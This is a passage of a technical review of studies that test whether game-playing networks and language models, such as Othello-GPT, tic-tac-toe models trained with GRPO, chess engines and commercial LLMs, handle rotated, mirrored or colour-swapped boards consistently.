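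To check that these neurons matter, they picked two patterns for each of the 60 playable squares, one along a diagonal and the other along a row or column. They switched off the neurons whose trees responded to one pattern, then measured how the network's probability for the square changed when that pattern made the square a legal move and when the other pattern did.

| Squares tested | Average fall in probability, targeted pattern | Average fall, other pattern | Probability cut by over 99%, targeted pattern | Probability cut by over 99%, other pattern |
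|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 60 | 0.057 | 0.031 | 5.8% of cases | 1.5% |
| The 48 furthest from the centre | 0.062 | 0.031 | 7.7% | 0.76% |

So the neurons serve particular directions, but even in the outer 48 squares the targeted move nearly always kept more than 1% of its original probability. Singh and colleagues take this to mean the network has other mechanisms that their trees don't capture.

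Neither project compared rules across symmetric squares. The 2024 researchers noted that their example rule doesn't hold at shifted locations, but a shift is not a board symmetry. Singh and colleagues compared diagonal patterns with rows and columns, but no rotation or reflection of the board turns a diagonal into a row or column. They reported averages over all squares, with a separate figure only for those away from the centre. Symmetric squares are equally far from the centre, so neither figure can separate them.

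A network full of local rules can still be symmetric. Suppose each rule has an equally strong counterpart for the square a half turn away, so that every rule for A4 is matched by one for H5. Rotating the game by a half turn then moves each neuron's activity to its counterpart, a change described by a fixed orthogonal matrix. Networks with built-in symmetry often contain such sets of matching rules. One can test a network for this kind of symmetry by checking whether every rule has a counterpart under each of the board's symmetries.

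A test for symmetry could start with the 75.2% of patterns that have a good detector. Othello transcripts have four symmetries, which sort most of the patterns into groups of four. If the rules come in matching sets, each group should have detectors for all four of its patterns or for none. If detectors were distributed independently of symmetry, only about a third of the groups would meet this condition (0.752⁴ + 0.248⁴ = 0.32).

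Singh and colleagues also released a tool that would help test for symmetry. A user enters a condition such as "C0 is blank, D1 is theirs and E2 is mine" (they number columns from 0), and the tool returns the neurons that respond to it. Rotating the board 180 degrees turns this condition into "F7 is blank, E6 is theirs and D5 is mine". One could enter both conditions, switch off the neurons returned for each, and compare how much the model's performance drops.

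### A symmetry failure that nobody measured

In their review of earlier work, Nagar and Tan write that Othello-GPT tracks the board and legal moves but does not generalise abstractions such as board symmetries. They cite *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability* (He, Ge and colleagues, 2024), but that paper does not contain the finding about symmetry. He, Ge and colleagues never rotated or reflected a game or compared symmetric squares.

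They studied a method for tracing a network's computations. They trained their own Othello model, with six layers and about 1.2 million weights, which reached 99.5% accuracy. Then they used dictionary learning, which rewrites each activation vector as a sum of a few entries from a long list of learned features. Some features represented the square just played, and others represented the state of a square or a legal move.

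He et al. then traced a few of these features back through the layers. In one position, the network detected that a disc had changed colour by combining features for three moves along one line, much like a logical "and". They say that their circuits come from particular inputs and that they don't claim a universal understanding of the model.

These features resemble the local rules that other researchers found, so they also don't show whether the rules come in matching sets. The mistaken citation doesn't affect Nagar and Tan's own experiments, which include symmetry probes of tic-tac-toe models, but the citation shouldn't count as evidence about Othello.

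### One network, two sets of labels

Among published experiments, the one in *MetaOthello* with Iago, a copy of Othello with scrambled move tokens, comes closest to testing whether the internal representation is equivariant. *MetaOthello* trained one network with Othello-GPT's dimensions on 20 million games of each kind, and the network predicted both almost perfectly. Linear probes for whether each square was mine, yours or empty then gave 192 directions for each game.

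The two sets had a cosine similarity of only 0.03 before alignment and 0.98 after it. The similarity before alignment seems to depend more on the tokens than on the rules, since it was about 0.95 between ordinary Othello and a variant that keeps the same tokens but turns over only the outermost two discs of a captured run.

A low raw similarity doesn't rule out a common structure, because the two sets of directions could have the same arrangement but a different orientation. Procrustes alignment tests for this. If the rows of matrices A and B are the two sets of directions, the method finds the orthogonal matrix R that makes AR as close as possible to B. The exact solution is R = UVᵀ, where UΣVᵀ is the singular value decomposition of AᵀB.

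A rotation in 512 dimensions has so much freedom that even shuffled probe directions reached 0.68. If all the directions in each set were perpendicular to one another, Procrustes could match them perfectly in any order. The evidence is therefore the gap between 0.68 and 0.98, which means that squares with similar directions in one game also have similar directions in the other.

The paper's intervention test goes further because it applies to whole activation vectors and uses new games. The experimenters paired Othello games with their Iago translations and fitted a single orthogonal matrix to the activations from all layers and positions. They then gave the network new Othello games, multiplied the activations at one layer by this matrix, and let the remaining layers run. Without the rotation, the network scored −2.9 for predicting the Iago moves, far below the 0 for uniform guessing. With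 the rotation, the score was nearly perfect at each of the first seven layers, so the same matrix could translate activations at different stages of processing.

At the eighth layer, the rotation worked well for the first prediction but worse as the game went on. No layers follow the eighth, so the rotation can only relabel an output the network has already computed for ordinary Othello.

None of this shows that the same neurons serve both games. Separately trained networks can also develop similar structures. Yuan and Søgaard aligned final-layer representations from pairs of different language models trained on synthetic Othello games and found similarities of 74% to 93%, though without a random baseline. But representational equivariance requires only a fixed map compatible with the later layers, not shared neurons, and *MetaOthello* found such a map.

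This still doesn't test board symmetry, because the network trained on both sets of tokens in full and scrambling the tokens isn't a rotation of the board. For a half turn, the matrix would have to swap the directions for A1 and H8. Iago games usually look nothing like legal Othello, so the network may be able to distinguish them and process them separately.

Even so, the result may show more about board symmetry than the paper claims. Iago games don't determine which token belongs to which square. Rotating the whole dictionary from tokens to squares by 180 degrees leaves the games and their probabilities unchanged. Four dictionaries therefore fit the training data equally well, one for each symmetry of Othello transcripts, and the one the experimenters used could not be determined from the data.

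The similarity of 0.98 favours a symmetric representation by about four to one. Suppose the network's representation of ordinary Othello were not symmetric, and its Iago representation matched it under only one of the four dictionaries. If the experimenters scrambled the tokens at random, their dictionary had a one in four chance of being the matching one. With a fully symmetric representation, all four would match. This is modest evidence from a network that the experimenters trained only once, but I know of no other result on Othello that bears on the question so directly.

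Repeating the alignment with the other three dictionaries would be a much better test and would require no new training, since the models and probes are public. A more direct test, using only ordinary Othello, would be to record activations for a set of games and for the same games rotated by 180 degrees, fit an orthogonal matrix to the pairs, and apply it to the activations partway through new games to see whether the network predicts the rotated moves. Running the same procedure on an untrained network would show how much of the fit comes merely from relabelling the tokens.

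## Tic-tac-toe: a test over every position

Nagar and Tan compared a model's tic-tac-toe moves across orientations of the board. They computed the best moves in every reachable position by searching to the end of the game. The comparison covers only the 4,520 of those 5,478 positions in which the game is not over. Nobody appears to have made the same comparison in Othello.

### Teaching language models the game

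Nagar and Tan started with three small language models that could already follow instructions: Qwen2.5 with 0.5 billion and 1.5 billion parameters, and Llama 3.2 with 1 billion. The prompt described the board row by row. The model wrote its reasoning and then gave its move as a number, from 1 to 9 for X and from 10 to 18 for O. It had to find any legal move in one task and the best move in the other.

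The models were trained with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning. The model writes several answers to the same prompt, and a scoring rule gives each one a reward. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training then makes answers with above-average rewards more probable and answers with below-average rewards less probable.

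The reward in the best-move task gave equal weight to legality, correct format and choosing a best move. Suppose the model writes four answers for one board, all legal and in the right format, but only one gives a best move. If each part is worth one point, the rewards are 3, 2, 2 and 2. After normalisation they become 1.73 for the best answer and −0.58 for each of the others.

The four answers in a group all concern the same board in the same orientation. *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) points out that a group gives no training signal if all its answers succeed or all fail, apart from a term that limits how far the model can move from a reference model. So if a model sometimes finds the best move in one orientation but never finds it in another, it learns about that move directly only from the first orientation.

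The larger Qwen model's best-move accuracy rose from 8.0% to 75.6% in its best setting. The smaller Qwen reached 42.1% and Llama 27.3%. The published agreement rates cover only the larger Qwen model.

### Two ways to divide the boards

Nagar and Tan trained separate models on two splits of the boards. The random split put 4,382 boards, or 80%, in the training set, and every test board had a rotated or reflected version among them. The orbit-level split put 3,825 boards in the training set and kept all their rotated and reflected versions out of the test set.

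Siblings can get into a test set even when the training set is tiny. *The Geometry of Logic* (2026) trains models to recognise winning lines in tic-tac-toe. It starts from ten boards and adds all their rotations and reflections, for 76 training boards. Of the 948 boards outside the original ten, 66 were siblings of those ten, and the experimenters removed them from the test set.

These are the results for the larger Qwen model:

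| Positions | Best-move accuracy | Agreement, all pairs | Agreement, unique best move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orbit-level split, training orbits | 72.9% | 56.7% | 60.0% |
| Orbit-level split, held-out orbits | 71.9% | 57.7% | 62.7% |
| Random split | 78.7% training, 77.1% held out | 56.1% | 60.5% |

In both splits, accuracy was almost the same on held-out and training boards, which is good evidence that the model did not just memorise answers. This doesn't show that the model used symmetry, because general rules such as completing a line of two also work on unfamiliar boards.

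The orbit-level model was about five points less accurate than the random-split model on held-out boards. It was also about six points less accurate on its own training boards, whose siblings were all in training, so missing siblings may not explain the gap on held-out boards. Part of the reason may be that it had 13% fewer boards to learn from.

### How often the moves corresponded

A policy that respects the board's symmetries would score 100% in the last column of the table. The model scored about 60%, so its policy is not equivariant.

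Agreement was no lower on held-out orbits than on training orbits. The differences of one and 2.7 points are well within the statistical uncertainty. But accuracy was also about equal on the two sets, so agreement should be similar on both whether or not the model used symmetry.

The rates for all pairs are lower because they include boards with several best moves. In the random split, 1,214 of the 2,119 pairs had a unique best move, and subtracting these leaves 905 pairs with an agreement rate of about 50%. The model was much more accurate on boards with several best moves, but its moves agreed less often across those pairs, as expected when moves tie for best.

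Nagar and Tan say the test covers every pair of symmetric boards, but the orbit sizes imply more than 14,000 pairs of unfinished positions, about seven times as many as they report. The rates may therefore come from a sample. They also calculate their confidence intervals as if every pair were independent, which gives about three points either way for the unique-best-move rate in the random split. Pairs from the same orbit can share a board, so the real uncertainty is probably somewhat larger.

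### Is 60% more than accuracy predicts?

Nagar and Tan conclude that the policy does not use symmetry. That is a stronger claim than saying it is not equivariant, because a model could use symmetry in some positions and still fall well short of 100% agreement. Testing the claim requires comparing the observed agreement with the rate that the model's accuracy alone would produce.

The study doesn't include this comparison, but the agreement formula given earlier makes it possible. The formula assumes that errors are independent, and the table below also assumes that they are spread evenly over three wrong moves. The expected rates are calculated from the published accuracies and are not results from the study.

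| Accuracy used | Boards it covers | Expected agreement | Observed agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 72.9% | All training boards, orbit-level split | 55.6% | 60.0% |
| 62.1% | Boards with a unique best move, random split | 43.4% | 60.5% |

On the first line, observed agreement is only slightly above what accuracy predicts. This would support Nagar and Tan if the 72.9% covered the same kind of board as the agreement figure, but it also includes boards with several best moves, which are easier, and apparently finished games, since the split sizes add up to all 5,478 positions. The model recognised finished games almost perfectly from early in training. The second line takes both accuracy and agreement from the same kind of board in the same split, and observed agreement is 17 points higher than expected. That is about 0.30 on Goel and colleagues' rescaled measure, where zero means independent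 answers and one means complete agreement.

The gap remains even if we assume only one possible wrong move instead of three. Two wrong answers would then always correspond, and independent errors would produce agreement of 52.9%, which is still below the observed rate. Successes in different orientations of the same position must therefore be correlated.

*More Accurate, Less Human* (2026), which compares image classifiers with people, gives an identity that applies here. If two answers count as agreeing when both are right or both are wrong, their agreement beyond the expected rate is exactly twice the covariance of their correctness. In tic-tac-toe, a positive covariance means that if the model solves a board in one orientation, it is more likely to solve it in others. The model could be using symmetry, but it could also be that some boards are easy in every orientation.

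Easy boards could produce the whole excess. Among boards with a unique best move, a player that always solved half and guessed among four moves on the rest would be 62.5% accurate. Its two moves would correspond one time in four on the boards where it guessed, so its overall agreement would also be 62.5%. These figures are close to the model's 62.1% and 60.5%, although the player doesn't use symmetry when it guesses. It might solve the easy boards by checking each of the eight winning lines separately.

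The agreement rates therefore neither support nor refute the claim that the policy makes no use of symmetry. It would help to know how often the model's wrong moves correspond when it is wrong in both orientations. For the imaginary player, this would happen one time in three. A much higher rate would suggest that the model processes the two boards in the same way, unless the matching errors were mostly in the centre, which every symmetry leaves in place.

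### Misreading the board

Some of the disagreement may come from how the model processes the prompt. When Nagar and Tan showed the same positions as grids of typed characters instead of describing them in words, the larger Qwen model's best-move accuracy fell from 73% to 44%.

In one of their examples, X threatens to complete the middle column and O must block at the top. The model, playing O, incorrectly described the board as full and chose the bottom-left square. The prompt gives each row as a unit but spreads a column over all three rows. After a quarter turn, the same threat would be in a single row, where the model might detect it more easily.

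A half turn also keeps rows as rows, although it reverses their order. If reading columns is the main difficulty, the moves should correspond more often after a half turn than after a quarter turn. Nagar and Tan report one rate for all the symmetries combined, so their figures don't show whether this happens.

### Looking for symmetry inside the model

Nagar and Tan also examined the larger Qwen model's activations at the last token of the prompt. They tested whether two boards from the same orbit had more similar activations than two unrelated boards from the same stage of the game. They report the AUC (area under the curve), which here is the probability that a randomly chosen same-orbit pair is more similar than a randomly chosen unrelated pair, so 0.5 is chance.

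The AUC was 0.70 before and after reinforcement learning. Related boards were therefore more similar than expected by chance, but training did not increase their similarity. Nagar and Tan acknowledge that part of this similarity comes from simpler features, such as related boards having the same number of pieces and similar patterns along their lines.

They also used a sparse autoencoder, a form of the dictionary learning described earlier, and reduced the result to a two-dimensional map. During training, the boards on this map became increasingly organised by the stage of the game, but never by orbit. By the study's measure, symmetry was noticeable in only 4 of 792 clusters. All four contained endgame boards, and Nagar and Tan attribute them to the stage of the game.

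Another of their statistics, F, is less convincing. They computed it for each property to compare the variation between classes with the variation within them. On the map's main axis in the twelfth layer, F after training was 2,330 for the stage of the game but only 12 for symmetry. But F depends strongly on the number of classes. If they used all 765 orbits as classes, an F of 12 means that orbits accounted for about 66% of the variation along the axis, compared with about 46% for the three stages of the game. These percentages favor orbits, because boards in the same orbit are always at the same stage and 765 small classes would account for about 14% by chance. The gap between 2,330 and 12 is therefore little evidence that symmetry is absent.

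All three tests have a more basic problem. They check for similar activations within an orbit, which is invariance, but choosing moves requires equivariance. The fixed-matrix test suggested for Othello would suit tic-tac-toe better, because a model could pass it even if boards from the same orbit never formed a cluster.

The similarity test also used a middle layer, while the move seems to depend on a later one. Nagar and Tan made 100 pairs of boards that differed in the location of one opposing piece and had different best moves. They ran the model on one board and replaced its activations at the answer position with those from the other. At layer 25 of 28, this made the model play the other board's best move in 66 pairs, compared with 10 when they replaced nothing. The same replacement at layers 13, 17 and 21 had no effect. A representation that matters for choosing the move could therefore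 form after the layer they tested for similarity.

### Why training might leave the asymmetry

Nagar and Tan attribute the weak symmetry to the fact that neither the architecture nor the reward encourages it. The transformer has no built-in board symmetry, and the reward depends only on the answer. If the model can find the right move from obvious features of the prompt, learning a more abstract description of the board does not increase its reward.

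The mathematics supports the part about reward. On symmetric data, averaging a model's probabilities over all orientations can lower the next-token loss and never raises it. In reinforcement learning, the same averaging leaves expected reward unchanged, because expected reward is linear in the probabilities. Suppose a model finds the best move with probability 0.8 in one orientation and 0.4 in another. Its average success rate is 60%, the same as if the probability were 0.6 in both, but the average next-token loss on the best move would fall from 0.57 to 0.51 nats.

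This equality holds for the orbit-level training set because the set contains every orientation of each of its boards. GRPO doesn't maximise expected reward exactly, because of its normalisation, but it still scores each board separately. The reward favours symmetry only indirectly, since a model that always found the best move would have to be equivariant wherever that move was unique. The model was far from always finding it, with 62.1% accuracy on boards with a unique best move.

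The explanation remains untested. Nagar and Tan did not train a comparison model with a symmetric architecture or with a reward for choosing corresponding moves.

### Larger models and other training

The study covers small models, one very simple game and boards written as text. Nagar and Tan varied the training data and the starting checkpoint but not the random seed, so another training run might give somewhat different agreement rates.

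It also can't isolate the effect of next-token training. The models had already learned from large amounts of ordinary text before reinforcement learning began. Nagar and Tan tried supervised fine-tuning on tic-tac-toe as a comparison, but the fine-tuned models only repeated the prompt. They don't report agreement rates for the original models, so the study can't show whether reinforcement learning made the moves more or less consistent.

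A little evidence comes from larger language models tested on Go. *TsuGO* (Bai, Ma and colleagues, 2026) gave models local problems about whether a group of stones can survive, with four possible first moves to choose from. Once mapped back to the original board, the models' answers matched their answers to the unchanged problems in 60.0% of cases after a half turn and 64.4% after a left-right reflection.

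These rates resemble the tic-tac-toe results, but the models were much less accurate, solving 26.7% of the original problems, 40.0% of the half-turned ones and 31.1% of the reflected ones. If errors were independent, answers would agree only about 25% of the time for either transformation. Shared difficulty explains the higher observed agreement less easily than in tic-tac-toe, because the models could have been right in both orientations in at most 26.7% of cases. Many of the matching answers must therefore have been the same wrong move.

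That could mean the models made the same misjudgement in both orientations. But they answered with a single letter, so a model that tends to pick one letter would also appear consistent if the options stayed in the same order. The test used only ten problems per model, too few to say much about any one model.

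## Chess: engines, language models and an image model

Researchers have run much larger symmetry tests in chess than the Go test. They have tested an engine that searches ahead, commercial language models that read the board as text, and an image model that draws its move on a picture of the board. Most of these tests compare the scores a model gives to equivalent positions rather than the moves it chooses.

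### An engine with small inconsistencies

Leela Chess Zero is an open-source engine that learned chess by playing against itself. Its neural network evaluates positions, and a tree search uses the network to look ahead. In 2023, *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* tested Leela with 400 search nodes per position, which is enough for superhuman play. Leela scores a position from −1 to 1, where −1 means the player to move will lose, 0 means a draw and 1 means a win.

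Positions without pawns or castling rights are rare in master games, so the researchers generated 200,000 of them at random, giving both sides the same four pieces. They transformed each one with seven rotations and reflections and recorded the largest difference in score. They tested the colour swap separately, on 400,000 middlegame positions from master games.

| Difference in score | Rotations and reflections | Colour swap |
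|---|---|---|
| Above 0.05 | 20.2% | 0.4% |
| Above 0.1 | 6.1% | 0.07% |
| Above 0.25 | 0.6% | 0.01% |
| Above 0.5 | 0.09% | under 0.01% |

Large failures are rare, but 0.09% of 200,000 positions is still about 180. A difference of 0.5 is half the distance between a draw and a win, so at least one of Leela's scores for each of these positions is badly wrong.

The first row differs fifty-fold between the two tests. Taking the largest of several differences explains only part of this. If each rotation or reflection changed the score by more than 0.05 in only 0.4% of positions, the largest of the seven changes would exceed 0.05 in at most 2.8% of positions. Comparing all 28 pairs among the eight boards would raise that limit to 11.2%, still well below 20.2%. The tests also use different positions, and a board with eight pieces on random squares is further from ordinary chess than a master's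 middlegame.

The input format could matter even more. An engine can turn the board round before passing it to the network, so that the player to move is always at the bottom. A position and its colour-swapped version then produce identical or nearly identical inputs, and the engine passes the test whatever the network has learned. This could explain the 0.4% result for the tested network, T807785, so the result is not good evidence of a learned symmetry unless the network's input is known to distinguish the two colours.

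More search makes Leela more consistent, but slowly. Raising the search budget eightfold, from 400 to 3,200 nodes, cut the number of failures by a factor of 3 to 6.6, depending on the threshold. The relationship was close to a power law, with each doubling of the budget removing about 31% to 47% of the remaining failures.

Stockfish, an engine with a different search method, also gave inconsistent scores. Hu and colleagues describe an earlier test of Stockfish on more than 40,000 positions, which found deviations from every expected symmetry. A replication that searched more deeply found much more consistent scores, and reported that for each position, the differences disappear beyond some depth. This makes sense because equivalent positions lead to equivalent games, and a deep enough search relies less on the evaluation function's estimates and more on the rules, which are exactly symmetric.

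Tests on random positions also underestimate the worst cases. The Leela researchers used a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combined and altered positions, to find those whose score changed most after a half turn. With 1,600 search nodes, the score changed by more than 0.5 in between 0.2% and 0.5% of the positions the algorithm examined, compared with 0.05% in a random search.

### Six language models and the half turn

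Hu and colleagues tested six commercial language models, which had no search to correct a poor initial evaluation. They gave each model a position as a FEN string and asked for a score in centipawns (hundredths of a pawn) from White's side. The prompt also told the model to check that the position was legal and to return no score if it wasn't. Gemini 2.5 Flash reasoned by default, and the other five models answered without reasoning first.

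The researchers evaluated 500 pairs of positions for each transformation. They made the positions for the half turn by playing random legal moves and then removing all the pawns. In the table below, a pair counts as consistent if the model gave both positions an ordinary score rather than a forced mate, and the scores correspond to within 300 centipawns. The last column compares two descriptions of the same position, the FEN string and a plain-language list of the pieces and their squares.

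| Model | Half turn | Left-right mirror | Colour swap | FEN and plain language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 2.8% | 73.2% | 71.0% | 97.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3.2% | 65.2% | 75.4% | 94.4% |
| DeepSeek Chat | 1.6% | 76.0% | 77.4% | 93.0% |
| Kimi K2 Turbo | 9.0% | 71.0% | 50.0% | 88.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.6% | 27.2% | 32.2% | 59.8% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 10.6% | 42.8% | 34.0% | 54.2% |

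All six failed on the half turn, although the test is easy to pass without playing chess well. A half turn changes the order of the letters in the FEN string but not how many there are of each, so a program that only counted each side's pieces would be consistent on every pair.

Kimi's figures are probably a little too low, because some of its calls exceeded the provider's rate limit and failed, and a pair with a failed call can't count as consistent.

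### Legal positions that models called illegal

Many of the failures seem to begin with misreading the board. The six models were given 3,000 half-turned positions in total and refused to score 1,367. In 1,324 of these refusals, the model described the position as illegal or impossible, and in 818 it claimed that one side had more than one king, although every position had exactly one king of each colour. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for instance, reported two white kings, on d1 and e1.

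The models refused only 355 of the same positions before the half turn, so the missing pawns can't be the main reason. A half turn moves White's pieces to the end of the board where Black's usually stand. The white king was on the seventh or eighth rank in 444 of the 500 rotated positions.

Strict checking for illegal positions doesn't explain the refusals either. In a separate test with 500 illegal positions, DeepSeek Chat rejected only 44.2% and Grok 4.1 Fast only 55.6%. Yet Grok left at least one position unscored in 387 of the 500 half-turn pairs.

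### Why the average gap misleads

On the half turn, GPT-5.1 had by far the largest average difference between its two scores, at 2,531 centipawns, compared with 997 for DeepSeek Chat and 627 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. These averages may not rank the models fairly, because they include only pairs with two ordinary scores, and the models differed greatly in how many such pairs they produced.

| Model | Consistent | Gap above 300 | At least one claimed mate | At least one position not scored |
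|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 14 | 352 | 9 | 125 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16 | 32 | 274 | 178 |
| DeepSeek Chat | 8 | 24 | 258 | 210 |
| Kimi K2 Turbo | 45 | 42 | 68 | 345 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 18 | 32 | 178 | 272 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 53 | 51 | 9 | 387 |

GPT-5.1 gave ordinary scores to both positions in 366 pairs, so its average includes most of its failures. Claude did so in 48 pairs. In more than half of the other pairs, it reported a forced mate in at least one of the two positions, and those pairs don't count towards its average. Stockfish had found no forced mate in any of these positions when the researchers built the test set.

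### Castling rights and other caveats

A half turn of the board gives an exactly equivalent position only when there are no castling rights. In 223 of the 500 pairs, the original position had castling rights that the rotated position can't have, because its kings and rooks no longer stand on their starting squares. These pairs are therefore only approximately equivalent.

The loss of castling can hardly justify a gap of more than 300 centipawns, because the researchers had kept only pairs that Stockfish scored within 80 centipawns of each other. The models also do poorly if we leave out the 223 pairs. Grok 4.1 Fast had the most consistent pairs, 53, which would be only 19% of the 277 exactly equivalent pairs even if all 53 were among them.

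The same problem affects 349 of the 500 left-right mirror pairs, which are not exactly equivalent. All 500 were subject to the same 80-centipawn Stockfish limit. The colour swap does not have this problem.

A more serious limitation is that the half-turned positions were unusual even before rotation. They were full of pieces, had no pawns and came from random play. All six models were less accurate on the original positions in this set than on those in any other. The low agreement rates may therefore come partly from the positions themselves, although the jump in refusals after the half turn must come from the rotation. Hu and colleagues suggest repeating the test on pawnless positions from real games and adding quarter turns, which they did not test.

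### Mistakes that survive a reflection

The mirror results are more favourable to the models. GPT-5.1's scores for the original positions in this set differed from Stockfish's by 359 centipawns on average, but its scores for a position and its mirror image differed from each other by only 181. If the errors in the two orientations were independent and normally distributed around zero, the average gap would be √2 times the average error, or about 508. So GPT-5.1 often misjudges both orientations in the same way. The effect is stronger in Kimi K2 Turbo, with an average error of 396 and a gap of 95. In Gemini 2.5 Flash, the error was 653 and the gap 747, much closer to what independent errors would give. (The averages leave out unanswered positions, so they don't cover exactly the same boards.)

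Shared mistakes like these could come from a common representation of both boards or from a crude rule. For example, a model that evaluates positions mainly by counting pieces will make the same error in both orientations because it ignores the same features in each.

A model can also fail the colour swap by leaving the sign of its score unchanged. In one published example, Stockfish scored a position at −447 and its colour swap at +425, since White now had the advantage that Black had before. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave −450 for both, which was almost exactly right for the original position but had the wrong sign for the swap. DeepSeek Chat gave −150 and +150, which are consistent with each other but much too close to zero.

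### The models tested

The researchers collected the outputs between 28 November and 1 December 2025, so the study doesn't test any of the companies' 2026 models. They used one of those models, Claude Opus 5.5, to check their analysis code.

The experiment also provides little evidence about models that reason before answering. The researchers tried the reasoning version of Grok 4.1 Fast, but it used more than 33,000 reasoning tokens for one short answer, so they chose the non-reasoning version to limit cost. Gemini 2.5 Flash did reason and scored only 3.6% of the half-turn pairs consistently, but 144 of its calls reached the token limit before producing an answer, and it differs from the other models in many ways besides reasoning. A fair test would compare the same model with and without reasoning.

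### An image model that draws its move

Razlighi, Mahdavi Amiri and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Next Best Move with Visual Diffusion Models*, report much smaller effects of mirroring and colour swapping. They further trained Qwen-Image-2.1, a general image-editing model, on three million chess puzzles from the Lichess server. Qwen-Image-2.1 is a diffusion model, which creates an image by starting with random noise and removing it step by step.

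The image model receives a picture of the board, always drawn from White's side, and a line of text giving the side to move. It must return the same picture with the moving piece's starting square tinted blue and its destination red. The model is not given the rules of chess. It found the right move in 56.0% of 10,000 held-out puzzles.

To test symmetry, the researchers transformed 2,000 of the held-out puzzles and measured how much accuracy changed. They also tested a video model that draws several moves in a row, and two programs that copy moves from the training data. The first program finds the training position that differs from the puzzle on the fewest squares and plays the move from that position. The second plays the most common move among the 16 nearest positions.

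| System | Accuracy | Change after colour swap | Change after mirroring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image model | 56.0% | +1.2 points | −1.9 points |
| Video model | 56.4% | +0.1 | −2.7 |
| Copying the nearest position | 18.6% | +1.2 | −4.3 |
| Copying from the 16 nearest | 27.0% | +0.8 | −6.9 |

The copying programs make no use of symmetry, so any difference in their accuracy between the two versions of a puzzle reflects how evenly the training data cover them. Their accuracy does not drop after a colour swap, presumably because the data contain similar puzzles for both colours. After mirroring, they lose about a quarter of their accuracy because the data contain fewer positions similar to the mirrored ones. The image model loses only about 3% of its accuracy on the same mirrored puzzles, so it is doing something more general than copying.

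Qwen-Image's chess training data probably didn't include mirrored boards, which might have made its task easier. The description of the training mentions none. The copying programs are further evidence, because they searched the positions that the model had trained on. If every position had been there with its mirror image, mirroring a puzzle would also have mirrored its nearest neighbours, and the programs would have done almost as well on mirrored puzzles. Qwen-Image could still have seen mirrored pictures in its original training, before it saw any of the puzzles.

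For models trained on one million puzzles, Razlighi and colleagues give an uncertainty of up to 2.4 points either way on the measured changes. The model trained on three million puzzles was given a test of the same size, so its loss of 1.9 points could easily be noise. However, every version of their model did worse on mirrored boards, losing between 0.5 and 4.0 points. They conclude that the model has learned this symmetry only approximately.

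Castling rights complicate the mirrored puzzles too, and the picture of the board doesn't show them.

The rate at which the model chooses matching moves on a board and its mirror image would be more informative than these changes in accuracy. Measuring it would take care because the diffusion model starts from random noise and can give different answers to the same picture. After the usual 20 steps, eight attempts all gave the same move in only 27.6% of puzzles. Razlighi and colleagues got more stable answers by reading the picture after a single step, when it shows several candidate moves as faint overlapping marks. Picking the strongest marks gave the right move in 62.5% of puzzles, and two attempts from different noise agreed in 89.4%. If the model also chose matching moves on mirrored boards about 89% of the time, it would be as consistent between mirrored boards as between repeated attempts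 at the same board.

### Text or picture?

The image model can't be compared directly with the six commercial models, because Hu and colleagues measured agreement between scores, while Razlighi and colleagues measured changes in how many moves were correct. In addition, the language models did worst on the half turn, which nobody tried on the image model. Almost all puzzles contain pawns, so a half turn would usually change the problem.

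A better comparison comes from systems that Razlighi and colleagues trained on the same one million puzzles. Qwen3-VL-8B is a language model that can read pictures, and Qwen3-8B is a similar model that reads only text. Both learned to write the move as a pair of square names. The researchers steered the "guided" image model away from pictures it had learned to associate with losing moves.

| System | Board shown as | Move given as | Accuracy | Colour swap | Mirroring |
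|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image model | picture | marks on the board | 31.8% | 0.0 points | −4.0 points |
| Image model, guided | picture | marks on the board | 40.9% | +0.5 | −1.6 |
| Video model | picture | marks on the board | 41.7% | +0.2 | −2.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | picture | text | 42.0% | −0.5 | −5.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | FEN | text | 40.9% | +0.4 | −7.1 |
| Copying the nearest position | – | – | 15.3% | +0.4 | −5.2 |

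Giving a language model a picture of the board instead of FEN made little difference. The two language models were about equally accurate, and their accuracy losses from mirroring differed by 1.6 points, which is within the uncertainty. If the text encoding were the main obstacle, Qwen3-VL-8B, which saw the picture, should have done clearly better on mirrored boards.

How the model gives its answer may matter more. A model that writes its move as text has to produce different tokens for the mirrored answer, and nothing in its vocabulary connects b1 with g1. The image model draws the same coloured marks in a different place. With guidance it lost 1.6 points, compared with 5.5 for Qwen3-VL-8B at nearly the same accuracy. But it lost 4.0 without guidance, and the two systems also differ in design and original training, so the comparison is only suggestive.

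A transformer can also read unusual FEN strings quite well if it has trained on enough chess. In *Out-of-Distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025) trained a transformer with about 270 million parameters to predict Stockfish's top move from the FEN string. The training set contained more than 500 million positions. They removed every position that can arise only after a pawn promotes, such as one with three white queens, then tested the model on such positions and on others that could not have been in the training set.

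| Test positions | Legal moves | Matches Stockfish's first choice |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary positions | 100% | 56.3% |
| More pieces of one type than a side starts with | 97.2% | 30.5% |
| Chess960 starting positions | 96.5% | 22.7% |
| Up to 15 white knights and 4 white rooks | 90.2% | 2.0% |

Chess960 is a variant that shuffles the pieces on the back rank. The model still made legal moves in nearly all of these positions, which it could hardly do if it misread the board as often as the commercial models seem to have. Its agreement with Stockfish's first choice fell much more than its rate of legal moves, partly because a starting position has many good moves. So FEN doesn't prevent a transformer from reading an unfamiliar board, although playing well on one is harder.

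None of these test sets consists of rotated or mirrored copies, but the Chess960 positions would make a convenient symmetry test. No back rank with a single king can be its own mirror image, so the 960 possible starting positions form 480 mirrored pairs. The ordinary starting position is paired with the one that has the king and queen exchanged. With castling rights removed, the two positions in each pair are exactly equivalent, so one could compare the model's move probabilities directly. Castling breaks this equivalence because a castled king ends up on the c-file or g-file, which are not mirror images of each other.

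### Rare orientations

The rarity of the transformed positions explains more of the results. In all the systems trained on puzzles, the colour swap changed accuracy by little more than one point, while mirroring nearly always lowered it more. The copying programs show the same pattern, which in their case can only come from which positions are in the training data.

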